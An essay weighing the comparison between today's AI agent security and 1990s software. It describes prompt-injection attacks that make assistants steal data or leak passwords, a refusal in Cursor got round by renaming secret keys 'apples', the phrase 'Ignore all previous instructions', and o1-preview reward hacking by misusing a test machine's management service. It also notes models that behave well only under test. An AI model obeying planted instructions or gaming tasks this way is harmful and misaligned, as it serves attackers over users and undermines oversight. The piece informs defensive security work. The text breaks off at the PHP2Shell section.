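# Is AI safety today like early software? The comparison and where it fails

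## What the comparison claims and who makes it

Security researchers, AI developers and commentators often compare AI with the software of the 1990s and early 2000s, which spread into homes and offices faster than its makers learned to secure it. Users faced years of crashes, viruses and emergency repairs. People who make the comparison usually mean that AI is at the same early stage, already widely used and full of faults, and that it will keep failing for years before engineers learn to prevent the failures. Most of them have language models in mind, which are programs that produce text in response to text. They worry most about agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line.

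One of the fullest statements of the comparison is Steve Newman's 2025 essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, in the newsletter Second Thoughts. Windows 95, Microsoft's 1995 operating system, let any program do anything to any data on the machine, and viruses used the same freedom until Microsoft moved its customers to a different system. Newman thinks AI agents are insecure for the same reason. An agent is useful because it can do almost anything, so whoever takes control of it can do almost anything too. The usual way to take control is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an AI model reads and the model obeys it as if it were an instruction from its user. Newman cites researchers who demonstrated 14 such attacks on assistants running on Google's Gemini model. They hid the instructions in shared documents, emails and calendar invitations, and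 could get an assistant to steal from an inbox or turn on a furnace.

Companies were releasing agents anyway. Newman knew of almost no attacks outside research, but he expected that to change, because personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s and viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years later. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was attributing incidents with agents partly to "immature safety practices in the agent ecosystem".

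Newman also concedes a difference, and it matters more than any of the similarities. In 1995 computer scientists already knew how to design a secure operating system, and Microsoft's difficulty was moving a huge stock of programs and customers onto one. For AI, he writes, nobody knows how to do the equivalent "even in principle". The research designs he mentions either restrict what an agent may do or make attacks harder without preventing them.

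### Models, prompts and agents

That gap comes from how developers make these systems. They train a language model instead of writing explicit instructions for it, as programmers do for conventional software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in stages, two of which matter most here. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strengths of the connections in its network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with examples of good answers and with rewards for outputs that human raters prefer. Most of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests happens at this stage. The result is a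 very large set of numbers, which an engineer cannot read through to find a faulty rule as she could with a program.

A prompt is the text a model receives, and it usually includes more than the user typed. Software puts the developer's standing instructions before the user's words in a single string. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the page's text is added to the string too. Training makes a model more likely to follow the developer's instructions than a stranger's, but doesn't guarantee it, and the string has no hard boundary between instructions and the material to be worked on.

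An agent runs a model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, and the model writes a next step, such as opening a page or running a command. The software carries out that step and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes the next one. Agents therefore take in a lot of text from strangers. A planted sentence that would only spoil a chatbot's answer can make an agent send an email or delete a file before anyone looks.

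### The 1990s at Black Hat

Like Newman, speakers at Black Hat 2025, a security conference in Las Vegas, compared the present to the 1990s. "It's the '90s all over again," said Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). His colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat had just shown how he used a few emails to get an AI customer-service agent built with a Microsoft tool to send him a company's customer records. Microsoft blocked the wording he had used and paid a reward for the report. Bargury doubted that this solved much, since an attacker can reword the instructions. Another Zenity demonstration supports his point. The coding tool Cursor refused to search a project for secret keys, but it did the search when the researcher asked for "apples" instead, having defined an apple as any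 string that began with the characters typical of a certain kind of access token.

Wendy Nather of the password company 1Password complained at a panel outside the conference that newcomers were "making the same dumb mistakes we made years ago". Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security told his audience that anyone curious about hacking in the 1990s could now try it. But Amiet and Bargury were describing somewhat different problems. Amiet talked largely about familiar vulnerabilities (faults that let an attacker make a system do what it should not) in the ordinary code of AI coding tools. His team found one in the code-review tool CodeRabbit, whose makers have since patched it, meaning they removed that one known fault from a product already in use. Bargury was complaining about the model's behaviour, where rewording a prompt gets around the fix.

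*The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem* (Crosley, 2026), a blog essay that puts agent tools at "1998 security maturity", contains the same mixture. Its main examples are two authorisation flaws in Cherry Studio, a desktop program for running agents. These are conventional bugs, and the specification for the protocol involved had described one class of them, along with the remedy, a year earlier. Crosley treats prompt injection separately, as a problem that programmers cannot cure by cleaning up the input. The likeness to 1998 is therefore closest in the ordinary software around a model, where the old remedies clearly apply.

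AI developers make the comparison too. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and likened it to the computer viruses of the early 2000s. He concluded that everyone needs to learn responsible use. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, accepted the comparison but disagreed about what made software safer. He argued that the average user never learned to avoid viruses, and that phones do better because their makers tightly restrict what programs may do.

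### Six comparisons and two predictions

The most systematic version is older than any of these. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (January 2025), Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues paired six problems in AI with six from computer security and drew a lesson from each.

| Problem in AI | Counterpart in software | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Memory corruption: an attacker's input overwrites a program's memory and may end up running as code | Without a clear line between code and data the defender cannot win; change the environment |
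| The search for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's training to refuse | The search for zero-day exploits, attacks that defenders have never seen | Defenders fall behind while attacks cost far less than defences |
| Safety training after pre-training | Late security additions to internet routing | Retrofitting leaves gaps |
| Reward hacking: earning a high score in a way the designers of the task did not intend | Network operators who announce false routes to draw in other people's traffic | Check the solutions independently |
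| A model that behaves well only under test | Malware that stays quiet on an analyst's test machine | Good behaviour in a test proves little |
| AI whose failure would be catastrophic | Spaceflight software | Use formal methods, which give mathematical guarantees |

The phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' standing instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. Professional code contains about 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines. NASA reduced that to 0.01 on one 400,000-line program by spending about $30 million a year on it.

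Williams-King and colleagues then predict that attackers will keep winning until developers build more principled defences, and that it will be hard to keep control of a model in the long run and to specify a reward that captures what people want. The evidence on the first prediction is mixed so far. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that prompt-injection attacks succeeded less often during 2025, but that December OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. The second prediction, about control, is so vague that hardly any outcome would refute it.

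By this account, some of the software problems chosen as counterparts have never reached the mature stage. Programs in C and C++ still suffer from memory corruption after decades of research, and the internet's main routing protocol is still insecure because a redesign would cost too much.

### A separate claim about old software

By 2026, many people who said the 1990s were back were making a different claim, that AI is exposing the faults of old conventional software. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects a return to the conditions of 1999 to 2004, when worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, did over $250 billion of damage in 2025 dollars. AI now finds flaws faster than organisations can patch them. By Healey's figures, organisations take 243 days on average to patch a flaw, while the time between a flaw's disclosure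 and the first confirmed attack has fallen in five years from ten months to three hours. He expects "years of hell", possibly followed by a better state.

Others are more optimistic about the outcome. Mint's *PHP cyber glitch* quotes Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, as expecting a "pretty chaotic period" and then software that is more secure from the start. He was speaking to the news agency AFP after an OpenAI model helped uncover two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Anthropic's security chief asked the industry to hold on for about 18 months, according to Business Today's *Things will "get a lot worse"*. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from one Anthropic-led project between April and July 2026, and presents them as progress. Lackey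 (2026), in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*, calls the repeat of history good news, though he writes for a venture capital firm with an interest in new security companies.

These forecasts may well be right, but they are weak evidence about whether AI systems will mature. A model capable enough to find thousands of bugs in other people's code may or may not be secure itself. The optimism also depends on fixes being permanent, as they can be in conventional code. Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that once defenders find a flaw, they can patch it and deny it to attackers "forever". Bargury doubted that Microsoft's repair had this permanence.

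### Reliability, security and alignment

"Immature" can also mean several things when applied to AI systems. One is that they are unreliable. Reliability is how consistently a system does what its makers intend in ordinary use, when no one is attacking it. Bengio and colleagues describe a model that was given a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The answer is a coffee bean, but the model answered "sugar cube" and explained at length why this fitted. No one had tampered with the prompt, and there is no sign that the model was trying to do anything other than answer. Such errors matter more in medicine. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

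Security is how well a system holds up against people who deliberately try to misuse it. Newman describes a test of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Researchers posted a Reddit comment in white text on a white background, invisible to a person, and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the hidden text, generated a temporary password for the test account and shared it with the attacker. It acted competently, but served the attacker's aim instead of the user's.

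Alignment is how closely the aims an AI system acts on match what its developers and users intend. Williams-King and colleagues recount how OpenAI tested its o1-preview model on a hacking exercise, in which the model had to break into a target program and retrieve a secret text. The target failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found the service that managed the test machines and used it to start the target. The model pursued the score by a route the designers had not intended, which is called reward hacking. This case was harmless and involved no attacker or incompetence.

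A system is mature when serious failures are rare, people understand their causes, and repairs last. It can be mature in one of these respects but not in the others. Nearly all the evidence that Newman and the Black Hat speakers offer concerns security.

### The argument in four premises

Few of these writers set the comparison out as an argument. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. Early software failed often, for many years.
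2. AI now resembles it in the respects that caused those failures.
3. What improved software will also improve AI.
4. The improvement will take a similar time.

Therefore AI faces years of failures, and then maturity.

The comparison's two predictions, that AI will fail as software did and that it will later mature, need different support. If AI shares the causes of software's failures, we should expect trouble. The prediction of maturity also requires that software's remedies work for AI, and so does any timetable, since there is no reason to expect AI to recover on software's schedule if it needs a different cure. Newman's essay supports the prediction of failures, but his concession about secure designs weakens the prediction of maturity. If he is right, the bad years should last longer than software's did, unless someone invents what is missing. Crosley offers a timetable, roughly 1998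 to 2005 for the web, but he also thinks that agents are moving faster and that their attackers improve with every generation of models.

Some critics find the comparison too hopeful because nobody can repair a trained model the way a programmer repairs code. Boyd Kane makes this argument about models in general, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes it about prompt injection. Others find the comparison too gloomy because a model can generalise from one correction to many cases, its developer can update every user's copy centrally, and AI can help with its own repair. For example, OpenAI used automated attacks to discover a new class of prompt injections against Atlas, then shipped a retrained model.

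## How software became more reliable

The comparison's first premise, that early software failed often for many years, is only partly true if we leave aside failures caused by attackers. Large and novel systems failed often, but most ordinary programs worked well enough, and by the mid-1990s few of the disasters experts had predicted had happened.

### The 1968 conference

In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty specialists from eleven countries to Garmisch, in Germany, to discuss "software engineering". The organisers chose the phrase to provoke, since it implied that programmers lacked the theory and discipline they needed and that established engineers already had. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) reports the discussion largely in the speakers' own words.

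The speakers complained mostly about large systems, which ran late, cost too much and often failed to work as planned. One of them, David, repeated an IBM estimate that its operating system OS/360 had taken at least 5,000 man-years of work, at over $50 million a year. Another, Graham, said people built systems the way the Wright brothers built airplanes, by building the whole thing, pushing it off a cliff, letting it crash and starting again. David blamed competition, which pushed companies to run research, development and production together. Opler expected errors to multiply exponentially as systems grew. David and Fraser warned that a malfunction could be a matter of life and death, and Dijkstra called the mass distribution of error-ridden software "frightening".

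But the same people described plenty that worked. Buxton said, "Ninety-nine percent of computers work tolerably satisfactorily." Kolence saw no crisis in payroll or sorting programs, only in large systems that were beyond anyone's design methods. Naur and Randell warned readers that the conference had dwelt on problems and understated the field's achievements. Hellige (2006) argues that the organisers greatly exaggerated the "software crisis" while offering recipes to solve it.

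The 1968 Garmisch conference is good evidence of what worried specialists but weak evidence of how often software failed, because nobody there measured this across the field. *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, a later look back at the conference, reports that the packaged software industry, which didn't exist in 1968, became very successful, while some large one-off projects still have the problems people complained of then. This suggests that the field's youth was only part of the trouble.

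### The Therac-25

The kind of malfunction David and Fraser feared occurred between June 1985 and January 1987, when the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine made by the Canadian state company AECL, gave six patients massive overdoses. Three of them died from the overdose or related complications. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

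The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X rays. To produce the X rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the machine fired at X-ray strength while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one she had requested. It often stopped like this, so she pressed the key to proceed. Her patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five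 months after the accident. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, couldn't reproduce the malfunction, and reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal dose.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by typing fast. Once an operator had entered the type of treatment, the software took about eight seconds to set a series of magnets. It should have checked for corrections throughout, but a programming mistake made it stop checking after the first magnet. If the operator made a correction after that point and finished within the eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to suit the new entry while another kept the beam settings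 for the old one. The program apparently never checked that the two agreed. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks finish.

Earlier use hadn't revealed the fault because it appeared only when an operator made a particular correction quickly enough, and this operator had become fast only with practice. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients on the machine over two years before its first accident. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant hours of use.

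An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault, but its users hadn't noticed because independent circuits kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. At the University of Chicago, the fault was only a nuisance that blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use the machine. After news of the Tyler accidents spread, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing what they had typed. AECL had not carried all of the Therac-20's protections over to the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The company's 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left any that remained out of the calculation.

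After the accidents in Tyler, AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to pull the cap off the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the letter inadequate because it described neither the defect nor the danger, and demanded a full plan of correction. AECL and the FDA were still negotiating in January 1987 when a machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed another patient.

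This time the fault was in a counter that the software used to track whether the turntable's position still needed checking. Any number other than zero meant "check". The program added one at every pass through a setup routine, which ran several hundred times per treatment. The counter could hold nothing above 255, so at every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment. AECL easily repaired the fault by giving the counter a fixed value instead of adding to it.

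By then the FDA no longer trusted software repairs alone. The final plan, from July 1987, corrected both known faults and added a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse, an independent sensor on the turntable and error messages that operators could understand. An AECL manager said that changes the company had planned after Tyler but not yet installed would have prevented the Yakima accident too. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote afterwards that he could not be sure every dangerous software fault was gone, but he was confident that the new protections would prevent a catastrophe if another one appeared. Leveson and Turner agree with this approach. They write that "there is always another software bug," so engineers should design machines in which no single bug can kill someone.

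Reporting also improved. In 1985 American hospitals were not required to tell manufacturers about accidents, and AECL told hospitals that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had reason to know of some. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report such incidents to the manufacturer and the FDA.

### Disasters that mostly didn't happen

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, written ten years after Tyler, the Oxford computer scientist Tony Hoare asked why there had been so few cases like it. Hoare was a leading advocate of mathematically proving programs correct, but hardly anyone had done so for a large program. Hoare (1996) wrote that in the 1970s it had been reasonable to expect unreliability to severely limit the size of programs. Professional programmers delivered code with one to ten errors per thousand lines (Williams-King and colleagues give a higher figure, so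 such counts are rough), and any error might in principle upset a whole system. Experts gave dire warnings about hospitals, aircraft, weapons and nuclear power stations. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year.

Hoare based his figures for deaths on a count by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. According to Hoare's summary, several thousand deaths had been reliably attributed to dependence on computers, but software errors explained only ten or so, mostly through wrong doses in radiation treatment. *Computer-related accidental death* (MacKenzie, 1994) divides the causes into physical causes, software error and human-computer interaction, and under the last it covers medical, military, aviation, robot and other industrial accidents separately. Hoare's numbers are loose, and the safest conclusion is that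 software errors caused a small share of the known deaths.

Even that share depends on what counts as a software error. Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, such as failing to anticipate a situation, rather than from coding errors. The Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors. It is also hard to classify, because an operator who continued after seeing "Malfunction 54" was responding sensibly to a badly designed display.

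A count of known deaths also misses those that were never reported or never traced to their cause. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the FDA heard of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Staff at Yakima recorded one patient's burns as "cause unknown" and suspected the machine only when it injured someone else a year later. MacKenzie's figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but the true number would have to be enormously higher to match the predictions of the 1970s.

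Hoare credits most of the improvement to ordinary engineering habits. Companies learned to review a project at every stage, from the requirements to the finished code, and to send back any design whose author could not convince colleagues that it was sound. When a test failed, the best teams corrected the error and also looked for the habit that had produced it. Teams maintaining large systems kept the tests that had caught earlier bugs and reran them, usually overnight, whenever somebody changed the code, because changes often bring old bugs back.

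Programmers also learned to distrust the rest of the system. They wrote code to discard implausible messages, to stop waiting when a reply was late and to restart the whole system quickly after a failure. In one kind of system, programs that searched for suspicious records and reset them to safe values raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. These programs sometimes lost data, which hardly matters in a telephone exchange, but Hoare would not recommend the method for air traffic control.

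Mathematics helped mainly by changing how people wrote programs. Research on proof encouraged structured programming, in which programmers avoid jumping from one place in the code to another so that people can follow the program. It also encouraged strict type-checking, in which a programmer declares what kind of value each variable may hold, and the compiler, the program that translates the code for the machine, rejects code that breaks the declaration. Type-checking is a structural fix, a change of design that removes a whole class of faults. According to Hoare, the best practice of 1996 was based on research completed more than twenty years earlier.

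Two later essays borrow Hoare's title and add to his answer. *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) objects that he mentions operators only as a source of error, although they also keep systems working. The Therac-25 supports this objection, since a hospital physicist and an operator found the fault that AECL's engineers had missed. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, on the computer scientist John Regehr's blog, reports that full proofs are still outside the mainstream, although programmers now widely use tools that scan code for shallow errors.

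Hoare compares the software of 1996 with what people had predicted, which is enough to show that the pessimists were wrong about reliability. But he gives no series of failure rates from the 1960s onwards, so we can't tell from his evidence how fast software improved. Anyone who wants to base a timetable for AI on the history of software would need to know that rate, and neither essay mentions that it is missing.

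### Why a few repairs go a long way

The pessimists had counted faults, but a program with thousands of faults can still be reliable if most of them hardly ever cause a failure. Suppose a program has ten faults that each cause a failure once a month, and ten thousand that each cause one every 5,000 years. Together they cause about 122 failures a year. The ten common faults account for 120 of those, and users run into them first. Once programmers have repaired them, the program fails about twice a year, although 99.9% of its faults are still there. Engineers call this improvement reliability growth. It slows sharply after the common faults are gone, because each further repair in this example would prevent only one failure every 5,000 years.

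Hoare compares the two kinds of fault to mosquitoes: a few bite right away and are easy to find and swat, while many more bite so seldom that people can live with them. He describes a mature system in which users find a hundred new errors a year, each expected to recur only once in 5,000 years. Such a system must contain about half a million errors. If programmers fixed every error users found and introduced no new ones, cutting the error rate by 20% would take a thousand years. Hoare concludes that, beyond a certain point, leaving such errors alone is better for both customer and supplier.

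Edward Adams had reached a similar conclusion at IBM in 1984. He asked whether customers should install repairs for faults that others had found but they hadn't encountered. A repair can introduce new faults, so it is worth installing only if the old fault was likely to cause trouble. Adams modelled failures as random events, with some faults causing them far more often than others. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a fairly small number of faults that caused frequent failures, which users discovered early in a product's life. Once the code had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to wait for a problem and then have it fixed.

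But reliability does not improve steadily. Hoare notes that suppliers often release a new version before the old one is stable, and the error rate rises sharply again. Programmers told him they spent nearly half their time correcting errors. Customers accepted the failures to get new features, so some of the unreliability people remember came from a decision to keep changing the product.

### How much a clean test can prove

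Testing works well for finding common faults. It is much worse at showing that dangerous ones are rare enough, and some simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose a system fails on a proportion *p* of its uses, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean trials, set that chance to 5%:

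(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system passes *n* independent trials without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

Running 3,000 trials without a failure supports a claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A claim of less than one failure in a million uses needs about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. For critical aircraft systems, engineers may want less than one failure in a billion hours. To show that by testing alone, they would have to run the system for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, described these limits of testing for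 critical software in 1993.

The Therac-25 shows that a good safety record can be weak evidence of reliability. Even if all of the first 500 patients at Tyler were unharmed, the failure rate could still have been as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, or about one patient in 170. AECL's safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justification. If that was the chance per treatment, it would have taken about 750 million treatments without such an error to support it.

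The rule also assumes that the program stays the same. After a repair, engineers are testing a slightly different program, so the earlier trials no longer count in full. The FDA insisted that AECL repeat rigorous tests after every modification, because a correction in one place might cause trouble in another.

The trials must also resemble real use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that hardware fails at random, as when radiation damages a component, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and are fixed by changing the design. The randomness in a program's failure rate therefore comes largely from what users do with it, so testers need to know the conditions of use before they can say how often it will fail. Khlaaf argues that nobody has defined those conditions for general-purpose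 AI models, and that this makes their risks intractable to evaluate.

Conditions can also change after a system goes into use. Tyler's operator became faster, and her corrections began to fall within the eight seconds that mattered. In Chicago, the fuses might blow three times a week while new students were learning, then not for months. The program was the same in both periods, but a tester who watched only the experienced staff would have thought it more reliable than one who watched the students. Attackers differ even more from ordinary users because they deliberately look for the rare inputs that cause a failure, so a program can be very reliable and still insecure.

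## How software security improved, and how long it took

The comparison's first premise fits security much better than reliability. Fixing the few faults that cause most everyday failures does little to stop an attacker, who needs only one of the thousands that remain and can then use it on other machines running the same program. Engineers improved security most by removing whole classes of fault, and they were slow to do it.

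### Windows 95 and its replacement

Any program on a Windows 95 machine could read or change any file because the system had no file permissions. Microsoft already sold a system that did, Windows NT, released in 1993. NT could store a list of the users allowed to open or change each file, and it checked the list whenever a program tried to open the file. But NT needed about three times as much memory as Windows 95, and many games and device drivers didn't work on it. Most home users stayed on Windows 95 and its successors until October 2001, when Microsoft released Windows XP, a version of NT for both homes and offices. Microsoft supported the last of the Windows 95 successors until July 2006.

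Moving people to NT did not solve every security problem. XP gave the first account on a home computer full administrator rights, so most programs could still change nearly everything. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in less than fourteen hours by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's web server, which ran on NT and its successor, Windows 2000. File permissions do little once an attacker controls a program that already has the permissions they want.

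On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Microsoft then stopped work on new Windows features for about two months while roughly 8,500 developers took security training and searched the existing code for vulnerabilities. In 2004 the company made a fuller version of this process, called the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory. Before writing code, a team had to work out how an attacker might abuse the design. Programmers had to avoid certain dangerous functions and run tools that scan for errors, and security specialists reviewed the product before release.

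Microsoft also made Windows' default settings safer. A free update to XP in August 2004 turned on a firewall by default, and Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007, ran ordinary programs without administrator rights. Microsoft's *Windows Vista One Year Vulnerability Report* (Jones, 2008) counted 66 vulnerabilities disclosed in Vista's first year, against 119 in XP's. Even if we trust Microsoft's count of its own vulnerabilities, that is a drop of less than half, five years after the memo. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers through a Windows vulnerability that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

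### SQL injection

In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web page and the site's database runs it as a command. Jeff Forristal described it in the hacker magazine Phrack in December 1998. The structural fix, the parameterised query, had been available to Java programmers since 1997.

PHP programmers had to wait longer for parameterised queries, because the language's original functions for MySQL, the database most of them used, didn't support them. PHP 5 introduced functions that did in 2004, but PHP's developers didn't remove the old ones until December 2015. In between, the easiest way to write a database query left it vulnerable to SQL injection, and criminals took advantage. In 2009, American prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez with using SQL injection, together with accomplices, to break into Heartland Payment Systems and other companies and steal some 130 million card numbers.

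In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010. He says a decade of leaks then led to better defaults, and that SQL injection is now rare in websites. He gives no measurements, and one ranking seems to contradict him. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, ranked SQL injection second in its 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous, up from third the year before. It ranked first in 2011.

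Both accounts can be true because they measure different things. MITRE took the vulnerabilities newly reported between mid-2024 and mid-2025 and ranked each type by frequency and severity. A flaw in an obscure plug-in counts as one report, and so does a flaw in a program that runs thousands of sites. Many websites now use frameworks, ready-made foundations for web programs, that send parameterised queries by default. An attacker who tries a site at random may therefore rarely find an SQL injection flaw, even though programmers still write them every day.

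The exceptions can still be serious. In 2023 a criminal group used SQL injection in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Calif, a security company, describes an attack on WordPress, the web-publishing software, that starts with SQL injection and gives an intruder who hasn't logged in administrator access. The safer tools have had faults too. Slides by the security company Synacktiv show a 2019 injection flaw in the query builder of Laravel, a popular PHP framework. If David C is right, SQL injection has declined a great deal in ordinary websites, but it still occurs 27 years after Forristal's article.

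### Memory-safety faults

C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, leave programmers to manage memory themselves. A program can write past the end of the space it has reserved, or keep using memory after releasing it. An attacker who controls the data in that memory can sometimes take over the program. James Anderson described the first of these mistakes in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and the Morris worm exploited it in 1988.

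For decades defenders mostly left the mistakes in place and made them harder to exploit. In 1998 researchers published a compiler that put a check value next to the address a program returns to after a task. Input that overran its space and overwrote the address would also change the check value, and the program would stop. Attackers found ways to overwrite other data instead. Operating systems then refused to run code from areas of memory meant for data, so attackers strung together fragments of code the program already contained. Address space layout randomisation hid those fragments by moving code and data to unpredictable places, until attackers learned to make programs leak an address. None of these defences reduced the number of mistakes. Matt Miller of Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory-safety faults, and that the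 share had hardly changed in twelve years.

Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes from the start. Java has done so since 1995, but it manages memory while the program runs, which sacrifices some of the speed and control an operating system needs. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, does much of the checking before the program runs. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after the program has freed it.

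Google has published the clearest record of what happens next. It began writing more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages, and added Rust in 2021. These are the shares of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory-safety faults, as Google's security team reported them in posts between 2022 and 2025:

| Year | Share of Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
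| 2025 | below 20% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2019 | 76% |

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not fall simply because other kinds of fault became more common. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, which the team fixed before release, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in Android's C and C++. Researchers have had less time to search the Rust code because it is newer, but a difference of more than a thousandfold is far too large for that to explain.

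### Does code get safer with age?

Google's plan for Android left most of the old C and C++ code in place. The plan worked because old code becomes safer as people repair it. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert, 2024) estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

Twenty years ago researchers were not sure that finding and fixing vulnerabilities made software more secure. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2005) examined a US government database and found no clear sign that years of this work had improved software. In *Milk or Wine*, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) studied a single system in more detail: OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. For each of 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, they searched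 the project's archive of changes to find out when it had entered the code.

Of these vulnerabilities, 62% were already in the first version of OpenBSD studied, from 1998. Lines unchanged since that version still made up 61% of the code at the end of the study, so the old code had produced about its share of the vulnerabilities. But people reported the old vulnerabilities less and less often, and the decline was too steady to be chance. OpenBSD was therefore becoming more secure, though slowly. The old vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, counted from the start of the study.

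Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, made a much larger measurement, with thousands of vulnerabilities from eleven open-source projects. The average vulnerability lasted over four years before somebody fixed it. The figure was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that a vulnerability nobody has found in ten years is as likely to come to light in the next year as a new one. If the average lifetime is *m* years, the share still unfixed after *t* years is

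e^(−*t*/*m*)

If vulnerabilities last four years on average, half are gone after 2.8 years, but 8% remain after ten years and 3% after fourteen. With OpenSSL's average of seven years, 14% remain after fourteen years.

These figures cover only the vulnerabilities that somebody found. If reports about a piece of code stop, it may have no vulnerabilities left, or the people searching it may have run out of ideas. Finding out which requires searching again with a better method.

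### PHP2Shell

In 2026 researchers did this to PHP. The language dates from 1995, and its engine is written in C. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) reports that the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP in 2024, concentrating on the most critical parts because the budget was tight. On 21 October 2026 PHP's developers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in.

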